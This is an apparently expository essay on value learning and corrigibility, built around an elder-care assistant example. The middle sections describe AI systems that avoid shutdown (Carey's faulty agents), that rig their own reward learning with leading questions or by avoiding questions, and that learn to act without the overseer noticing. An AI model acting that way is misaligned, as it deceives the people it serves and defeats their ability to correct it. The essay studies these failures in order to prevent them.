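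If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below a half, uses the average estimate of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains about 4 on the robot's. Maria would do something similar by telling the assistant to keep quiet about the pills but to ring her daughter if she ever falls, even though she doesn't expect to fall.

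The model assumes that Maria knows her own $\theta$, but she may never have thought about whether her daughter should hear about missed pills, and the assistant's question might lead her to form an opinion. The model also assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed, which is doubtful because, as LessWrong's overview points out, human values are somewhat changeable and a powerful AI could affect them.

### Playing larger games

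For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because planning over every possible belief about $\theta$ takes an enormous amount of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method also works when the human is not perfectly rational. Later games still had fewer than 20 possible goals.

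Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human player builds a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, working from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for every mistake. Some help, such as digging out a foundation whose outline the player has marked, requires almost no knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

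The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because the clearest pattern in its rewards early in training was that placing blocks tended to be a mistake. The best of several modified versions still built only about 7 per cent of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building.

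Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the Go-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan ahead. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the simulated player took from about 200 to 158.

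An assistance game also needs a planner for the human player. The team compared several planners with the recorded play of five people. A planner close to the noisy-choice model was by far the worst at predicting what the people did, and it built houses much faster than they could. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly because small errors accumulated. The most useful planner combined imitation with some looking ahead. Apparently the noisy-choice model, which most work on inferring values has relied on, fits real people badly even when they are copying a blueprint.

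With this better planner as the player, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house, and the player needed 179 actions instead of 245. The researchers compared it with two assistants that resemble current products. One predicted the player's next moves and made them when confident, like the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. It built 2.3 per cent of the house. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human helper and built 2.9 per cent. Real players rated the expert human helper 4.0 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They were impressed that the assistance-game assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others itself.

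Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a system's responses shape its policy. They found it hard to apply because people can't easily say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. So their results don't yet support the claim that assistance games beat the usual way of training chatbots.

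They do sketch how the method might extend to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, another would learn to help, and a third would judge from a written description whether the task was done. The helper would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the user wouldn't raise its score. This seems promising for code with hidden tests, but less so for Maria. The written description takes the place of $\theta$, and researchers turned to value learning because nobody could write that description.

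Two papers from July 2026 address the computing problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who both learn over repeated rounds without a central controller. It gives efficient algorithms that eventually earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computing problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

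*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) presents a shortcut for robots that have to plan on the spot. The robot looks only a short way ahead and does a few rounds of reasoning about how each player would respond to the other. The paper shows that this gives the exact solution whenever a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, which includes Maria's case if one question to her is enough.

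### Why would an uncertain agent let itself be switched off?

The same reasoning that makes the assistant ask Maria might also make a machine accept being switched off. A machine with a fixed goal normally has a reason to resist, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which the robot moves first. It can carry out a plan worth $U$ to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximise $U$ but is uncertain what $U$ is.

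If the human is rational, she stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative. The robot can therefore reason that if she lets it continue, the plan was good, and if she stops it, the plan was bad and it is better off stopped. Waiting beats the better of the other two options by

$$\Delta = \min\big\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

This is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. In Maria's case, the plan is to tell the daughter, and staying silent corresponds to being switched off. Compared with silence, telling is worth −14 if Maria puts privacy first and +16 if she puts health first. Waiting for Maria's approval is worth 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, and subtracting 1 for the burden of asking gives the 5.4 in the table.

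The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about whether the plan is good. If the robot thinks she is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. The less reliably she chooses, the less her choice is worth. With the numbers in the table, if Maria's answers are right 80 per cent of the time, the assistant should still ask her (asking is then worth 2.44), but if they are right less than about 64 per cent of the time, it does better to stay silent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

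When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they can express this trade-off exactly:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets a plan of value $U$ go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $P(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain of the plan's value and when her decisions track that value more closely, and less reason when it is confident that the plan is very good or very bad.

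Later work removes some of the special assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a human with limited rationality who sends messages about her preferences. They again find that the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

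Making an agent as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. A very uncertain assistant would keep checking with Maria about things it should have learned long ago, or wouldn't know which plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

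### What happens when the agent stops being uncertain?

Suppose Maria has lived with the assistant for a year and it is now 98 per cent sure that she puts privacy first. Staying silent is worth 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 6 = 3.8, and asking is worth 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 10 − 1 = 3.12, so the assistant stops asking. With these numbers, it asks only while the probability is between about 7 and 94 per cent.

An agent that defers because it expects to learn something has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it thinks the person can teach it. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. "The Off-Switch Game" proves a version of it: a robot that is certain what the human wants will leave the decision to her only if she is perfectly rational. The paper also points out that she may not be the robot's only source of information. A robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs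 elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to carry on.

Supporters of the approach can reply that this is how a good assistant should behave. If 0.98 is the right probability, then asking every time would annoy Maria 50 times to prevent one mistake, which isn't worth it according to the values in the table. I think this reply is correct, but only if the probability came from a sound model of Maria.

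The assistant may not have learned what Maria values. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.6 that she puts privacy first, and assumes she is three times as likely to grumble at a question if she does. After three grumbles, the probability rises to about 0.98. But if Maria grumbles at everybody before breakfast, whatever she values, the grumbles aren't evidence of her priorities. The probability should still be 0.6, and asking is still worth 5.4, compared with 0 for staying silent. By then the assistant has stopped asking, so it has also lost its best chance of finding out.

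Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how such errors can undo the off-switch result. He asks whether these agents are corrigible, meaning they cooperate when people try to correct them or shut them down. In his basic game, a system chooses between a safe plan, worth 1, and a risky plan, worth 2 or −50 with equal probability depending on the human's $\theta$. One system in ten has a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it values the bad outcome at +54. A faulty system therefore takes the risky plan and causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games. These losses contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, and the gains from the other games are too small to offset them.

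Adding an off switch doesn't help. The human's order to stop is evidence about $\theta$, but the faulty system prefers the risky plan for every value of $\theta$, so no such evidence can change its choice. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. Carey invented the probabilities and payoffs, so they don't indicate how common such errors would be. But the example does show that uncertainty protects people only against the mistakes that the designers included among the possibilities.

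Carey goes through several repairs:

- Hard-code the system to stop when told to. This works until the system finds a way to avoid the situations in which anyone can give the order.
- Pay the system a large reward for shutting down. Then the healthy systems shut down too, and nobody gets any use out of them.
- Pay it exactly what it would have earned by continuing. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it something, but a tiny gain from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to tip the balance.

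In another proposal, by Milli and colleagues, the system obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey's counterexample is a system that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order, so it passes the test, and then it performs the bad version each time. Maria's assistant would do this if it classified both "tell my daughter I'm well" and "tell my daughter I skipped a pill" as "message the daughter".

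He would rather have a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong, and that the system has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a module is feasible but doesn't construct one. It would move part of the decision out of the utility function and into a fixed override.

### Steering the evidence

Even an agent with a good model of Maria may be able to influence what it learns from her. Suppose the assistant could ask a leading question, such as "You wouldn't want your daughter to worry, would you?", to which Maria always gives an answer that counts as putting health first. If the assistant treats whatever Maria says as what she values, the leading question is worth 10 − 1 = 9, more than the 5.4 for an honest question. If the assistant recognises that she would give this answer whatever she values, it learns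 nothing from the answer. Its best option is still silence, which is worth 0, so the leading question is worth 0 − 1 = −1.

The difference lies in the term $P(U \mid h)$ in Dewey's formula. The history $h$ includes the agent's own actions, so a careless rule for turning histories into probabilities lets the agent choose its own values. Armstrong had called this motivated value selection in 2015, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define precisely what a learning process needs in order to prevent it. They call a process unriggable if

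$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, from any point in the history onwards. In other words, the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. The leading question fails this test because it raises the expected weight on health from 0.4 to 1.

Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent advises. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Even with a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, the child asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor, although asking the father would have scored one point higher under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabelling its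 reward functions can make any riggable process waste reward in this way.

The learning process should be uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition than being unriggable. It means that facts about the environment determine the right reward function, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. To see why being unriggable isn't enough, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the program does best by swapping the rewards and then losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

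The paper offers a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If it must instead maximise what the person *would* have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note achieves nothing. The researchers tested this idea in a small grid world where an agent can visit either parent before fetching money or a stethoscope, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's advice as correct.

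| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
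| Both give the same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for an assistant. The agent has enough information to predict the answer, but it avoids the question because hearing the answer would lower its score. Maria's assistant could do the same by never raising a subject on which she is likely to say no.

An uninfluenceable learning process requires the designers to get a great deal right beforehand, because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem in cases like Carey's examples, where the designers got something wrong beforehand and people needed to step in. The designers would also have to define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". For Maria's assistant, they would have to define whether a tired nod at a leading question counts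 as agreeing.

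## What if the agent's concepts differ from ours?

Designers have to define "agreeing", and everything else the assistant values, in terms it can represent. A utility function takes descriptions of the world as input, and the agent can get these only from its world model, which it uses to predict what will happen. *Values*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, points out that this model is usually a greatly reduced version of the world. If the assistant's model leaves out whether the daughter heard about the pill from Maria or from a machine, outcomes that differ only in this way have the same description. They therefore get the same utility, and no choice of numbers can make the assistant prefer one to the other.

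Maria also values some things she can't observe. She wants her daughter to trust her, but she can only infer that trust from phone calls, visits and tone of voice. Statisticians call such a variable latent, meaning that a model includes it to explain what people observe. Dignity and friendship are latent too.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that latent variables make it hard even to say what a value learner should learn. He sets aside forgetfulness and bias by imagining a person who reasons perfectly and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The argument goes roughly like this:

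1. Most of the variables in a person's world model are latent. Light reaches the eye, and the person infers trees, cars and other people.
2. What the person values depends mostly on these latent variables, including some they will never think about, such as the happiness of strangers.
3. The person cares about the real state of these things and not about their own estimate of it. Maria wants her daughter to trust her, and a convincing pretence wouldn't do.
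4. The latent variables belong to the person's model, and may match nothing in the world or in the machine's model. Someone could care about the happiness of ghosts.
5. A machine that uses the person's model therefore inherits its mistakes, while a machine that uses a better model may have nothing to put into the person's utility function.

The pointers problem is to find out what a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth doesn't expect every such variable to correspond to something, since probably nothing corresponds to a ghost. But "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree helps predict what other trees are like.

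The third premise causes trouble for any machine that learns from people's reactions. In Wentworth's example, a machine shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low when a news broadcast shows mass graves, but not when the killings don't appear in any picture. The machine infers that people prefer unreported genocide to reported genocide. Similarly, if Maria complains only on the days when she finds out that her assistant has told her daughter, the assistant might learn to tell her daughter without Maria finding out.

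Asking people to rank the machine's actions instead doesn't help much. They can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and some actions don't fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern thinker's model.

Wentworth also finds a gap in the behavioural evidence that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem depends on the observer not knowing the planner. In Wentworth's case, the observer knows that the planner is perfect but still can't infer from behaviour how much the person values things that their choices never affect.

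Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, replied in a comment on *The Pointers Problem* that designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching one model to another. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, and they have views about what to do next. He thinks a machine should learn how people would endorse revising their concepts, which may differ from how they actually revise them. This is a sensible approach to ghosts, but it requires the assistant to infer more from the same evidence. What Maria would endorse on reflection is another latent variable, and she may never have considered the question.

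### When the agent changes its own model

An agent can also outgrow the concepts its designers used to write its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent replaces its model of the world (its ontology) and its old goal may no longer have a definite meaning. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

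Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which remain defined whatever model of the world the agent adopts. AIXI does this with its reward signal. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that only represents those events.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, a table $T^x$ of the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and a table of the sensor readings to expect in each state. The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and for a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, that goes the other way. With a good pair of maps, either model can simulate the other. For instance, the agent should be able to translate a new state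 into old terms, predict the effect of an action with the old model, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts:

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x$$

A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch in predicted movements and sensor readings. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new central cell was split almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand end got a value of 1 and every other cell got 0, which is what most people would want.

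The result is less obviously right for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have made the new central cell worth about half as much as the goal itself. Whether that makes sense depends on why somebody wanted the agent in the second cell, and the map doesn't include that reason.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. Even a perfect version would match states by what they lead to and their sensor readings, while people often judge them by other features. Suppose the assistant's old model has two states, "daughter told" and "daughter not told", and the new one adds a state in which she has worked it out from a pharmacy bill. She will behave as if someone had told her, so the map would probably classify this state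 as "told". But Maria might not consider this a betrayal.

### Inferring values through the wrong concepts

*Values* describes alignment as the same difficulty between two agents, a human and a machine, whose world models are bound to differ. An observer can therefore have the better model and still misread the person. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes this person knows what the lane is for might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

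Their model adds one unknown to inverse reinforcement learning. People plan with a construal, a simplified version of how the world works that leaves out details they haven't noticed or don't think worth the effort. The observer sees a path $\zeta$ and has to infer both the reward function $R$ and the construal $\tilde{T}$:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

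The standard method fixes $\tilde{T}$ at the true dynamics $T$, so it has to explain every detour by what the person wants. If the observer then acts on the inferred values, ignoring the construal can change the value of its policy by up to

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the weight on each step relative to the one before. The first factor is 90 times the largest reward when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when it is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding could matter a great deal if the task looks far ahead. This is a ceiling, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

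Rane and colleagues tested the idea with simulated walkers in three small mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and some square blocks, a few of which have notches that a walker can pass through. The pink goal could stand for a bakery in a courtyard, the yellow goal for a fast-food restaurant outside it, and the notches for unlocked buildings. Some walkers know about the notches, and others treat every block as solid.

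Inferring preferences is hard when a walker prefers the pink goal but doesn't know about the notches. She can reach it in only one of the three mazes, so she goes to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard observer concludes with great confidence that she prefers yellow, while the observer that also infers her construal correctly identifies pink as her preference. The two observers do about equally well when the walker knows about the notches.

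One hundred people then viewed the paths and judged what each walker preferred. Between 98 and 99 per cent were right in the three easier scenarios, and 70 per cent were right in the hard one. The participants' average answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that infers construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard observer.

These correlations are weak evidence, because each rests on only four scenarios and the two observers disagree mainly about one of them. The instructions also told participants that a walker might overlook the notches and would always choose her favourite goal if she thought she could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this information when they have it, but not how often they think of it unprompted. The successful observer also had help, since the researchers programmed in the one misunderstanding it needed to consider.

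Still, the error is easy to recognise outside a maze. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. Maria may think her tablets are only for days when she feels ill. If the assistant assumes she understands them as her doctor does, her skipped doses look like indifference to her health.

A few months later, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argued more generally in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines must align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values. The maze experiment supports the narrower claim that an observer needs to represent how the walker sees the blocks, but doesn't need to share her view. The successful observer was right about the blocks where she was wrong. An assistant can likewise understand Maria's mistake about the tablets without making it. It does need concepts at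 least as fine as hers, because otherwise it can't represent all the distinctions she makes.

### Splitting an option into finer ones

An agent whose concepts are too coarse may be able to improve them by thinking further about its options. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that under certain conditions an agent should expect to gain from doing so. Their agent hasn't yet noticed some of the distinctions it would care about. Dewey's value learner, by contrast, is uncertain which of several utility functions is right, but each of them already assigns a number to every history.

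They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of decision theory in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. Each proposition has a probability and a utility, and a further question can always split it into finer propositions. For example, "tell the daughter" splits into "tell the daughter with Maria's consent" and "tell the daughter without Maria's consent". In general, an option $A$ splits into $A \wedge B_1$ and $A \wedge B_2$. The agent doesn't know beforehand what utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ the parts will have, or what share $q$ of the probability of $A$ will belong to the first part.

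The refinement reflection principle limits what a rational agent can expect from this:

$$U_0(A) = E\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big]$$

In words, the present value of the option equals the value that the agent expects it to have, on average, after closer thought. An agent that expected the option to look better on reflection should already have valued it more highly. London and Mohseni also assume that the agent thinks the two parts might differ in value. They then prove that splitting an option that is currently among the best raises the expected value of the best available option:

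$$E\big[\max_{X \in \mathbb{A}_1} U_1(X)\big] > \max_{X \in \mathbb{A}_0} U_0(X)$$

Here $\mathbb{A}_0$ is the set of options before the split and $\mathbb{A}_1$ is the set after it. The result holds because the larger of two numbers is at least their weighted average, and exceeds it whenever the two numbers differ.

Suppose telling the daughter and staying silent are both worth 0 to the assistant. On reflection, it distinguishes telling with consent, worth +8, from telling without it, worth −8, and gives the two equal weight. The average value of telling is still 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0, but the assistant can now choose to tell with consent, which is worth 8. If it had expected an even chance of finding this difference, and otherwise expected both kinds of telling to be worth 0, the expected gain from reflecting would have been 4.

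When setting up the framework, London and Mohseni define a quantity $V(X) = P(X) \cdot U(X)$, which multiplies an option's utility by the agent's credence that it will take that option, and they describe the gain from refinement in terms of $V$. However, the theorem and its proof compare only $U$, and the theorem would be false for $V$. Suppose an agent expects to choose an option worth 10 with probability 0.6, and the alternative is worth 0. The first option has a $V$ of 6. If it is split into two equally likely parts worth 9 and 11, the better part has a $V$ of only 0.3 × 11 = 3.3, although the agent can now get 11 instead of 10. Comparing $U$ is sensible because an agent that decides on an act makes it happen, however unlikely it seemed beforehand. Credence still enters the theorem through $q$, which sets each part's weight in the average.

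The basic theorem assumes no penalty for reflection. London and Mohseni also consider the case where each refinement carries a fixed penalty and later ones bring smaller gains. The agent should then continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. If successive questions would gain the assistant 4, 1.5 and 0.5, and each carries a penalty of 1, it should ask two and stop, for a net gain of 3.5.

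The theorem also assumes that the agent can choose either part, which is a more serious difficulty in Maria's case. London and Mohseni acknowledge that an agent may draw distinctions it cannot act on. The assistant can decide to tell the daughter, but only Maria can consent. If it tells her without knowing whether Maria would agree, it still gets the average of 0, however clearly it understands the difference. The finer concept gives the assistant a reason to ask Maria first, but it gains only if it can get her answer. It would then tell the daughter if Maria agrees and stay silent otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 before subtracting any loss from asking.

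The theorem also measures improvement by the agent's own new utilities. Suppose the two parts are equally good for Maria, but a faulty estimate assigns +8 to one and −8 to the other. The agent then counts a gain of 8, although Maria gains nothing. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options the agent has overestimated, so drawing many fine distinctions from little evidence could make its choices worse.

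Another result from London and Mohseni applies when the agent has no conversion rate between privacy and health. If one option is better for privacy and another is better for health, splitting one of them into more specific options may reveal one that is better for both, so the agent doesn't need to trade one value against the other. The assistant might notice that "contact the daughter" includes suggesting that she visit for lunch, which could help Maria's health without revealing her secret. The theorem guarantees only a positive probability of finding such an option, and only if the agent already believes there is a real chance that one exists.

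Finer descriptions can help two people in the same way. An arborist and a baker fighting over a rare orange may discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In a formal bargaining model of such a case, where the two sides have exactly opposite priorities, the finer description doubles both sides' payoffs.

None of these results shows where the agent should split. The assistant could split "tell the daughter" by time of day, message length or Maria's consent, and the theorem applies to any split that might affect the agent's utilities.

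### Would different learners find the same concepts?

A more optimistic view is that the world itself favours some distinctions, so that different learners will tend to find the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts contain its own. Suppose two agents observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses latent variables to explain what the parts have in common. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

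- **Mediation:** once an agent knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part is enough on its own to determine $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. An agent can measure it in any reasonably large region, and once it knows the temperature, the details of one region reveal almost nothing more about a distant one.

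Suppose two agents make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the first agent's latent variable is natural and the second agent's also satisfies mediation, then the first variable is a function of the second. Mediation requires the second agent's variable to carry everything the two parts share. By redundancy, both parts contain the first agent's variable, so the second agent's variable must contain it too.

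Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent variable. The guarantee holds in both cases only if each part alone determines the first agent's concept, which is the redundancy condition.

The result is robust to small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each has more heads or tails. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first had more heads or tails, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

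This partly answers the pointers problem for concepts like temperature, and perhaps for trees. It is less clear that it helps with trust. For trust to be a natural latent, an agent would have to be able to infer how far Maria and her daughter trust each other almost entirely from how they talk on the phone, and equally well from how the daughter behaves when she finds the pill bottle. But people often keep talking warmly to someone they have stopped trusting. Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only when the two parts are independent given some quantity that an agent could compute from either part alone.

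The requirement of equal predictions is also demanding, because people want machines that predict better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell allow for small failures of mediation and redundancy, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that a small disagreement about predictions can leave two agents with very different latents. Its counterexample mixes two hypotheses about a pair of million-bit strings. Under the first the strings are identical, and under the second they are independent. One agent puts all but $2^{-50}$ of its probability on the first hypothesis, and the other puts all but $2^{-50}$ on the second. By the usual measure their predictions differ by less than 50 bits, yet one has a natural latent of a million bits and the other has an empty one. The example is artificial, and both agents would agree about the hypotheses after seeing a single pair of strings,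 so this particular failure may matter little for agents that learn from the same experience.

Researchers have also had trouble with a proof that would help them find natural latents in data. The proof was meant to show that whenever a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent exists, the kind defined above exists too. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes the stochastic kind as relatively easy to test for, by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of work on it. The flaw didn't affect the theorem about translating between agents, and a replacement proof appeared in August 2026.

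Wentworth and Lorell give several pieces of evidence that concepts converge in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so infants must have most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. They also cite the discovery of apparently human concepts inside neural networks, and 2024 work by Huh and colleagues on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable.

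More recent tests of that hypothesis are less encouraging about fine distinctions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that image and text models share coarse categories, but that neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced fine-grained agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score as more similar merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, though different networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), by contrast, found that relations do converge across the whole space, but it also found much weaker convergence under stricter tests of distance.

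Networks that represent an input similarly may use it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a similarity score where 1 means the same structure. The score was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. Untrained networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones, so much of the similarity seems to come from the networks' architecture rather than what they learn about the world.

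Rough agreement with our concepts is probably enough for an assistant to know what a daughter or a pill is. It is much harder to distinguish telling the daughter with Maria's consent from telling her without it, because the message, the recipient and the news can be the same in both cases.

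## Do human-like representations make human values easier to learn?

If the assistant groups actions roughly as Maria does, one complaint from her can teach it about many actions. Suppose she objects when it tells her daughter about a skipped pill. If the assistant represents this as a broken confidence, it will also be more careful about telling her sister about a fall. An assistant that represents the first message as about pills and the second as about accidents will probably need a second complaint to learn the same thing.

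### Measuring representational alignment

The usual measure compares judgments of similarity. A person rates how similar two items are, for every possible pair in a set. The machine rates the same pairs, or researchers calculate its ratings from the distances between its internal representations. They then correlate the two lists:

$$R(T,S) = \rho\big(k_T(X),\,k_S(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the set of items, $k_T(X)$ is the list of the person's similarity ratings, $k_S(X)$ is the machine's list, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A set of $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 50 actions need 1,225 ratings. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings. It is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

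Suppose Maria and two assistants rate three ways of not taking a pill on time:

| Pair | Maria | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting it and taking it late | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Forgetting it and refusing it | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Taking it late and refusing it | 10 | 45 | 35 |

Assistant A has a correlation of 1 with Maria, although its numbers are quite different from hers. Assistant B has a correlation of 0.5. It seems to group the events by whether she swallowed the pill, while Maria groups them by whether she meant to.

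Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, also measured how often two systems agree on whether one item is closer to a second or to a third. In their data, this measure was almost interchangeable with Spearman's correlation (the two correlated at 0.992).

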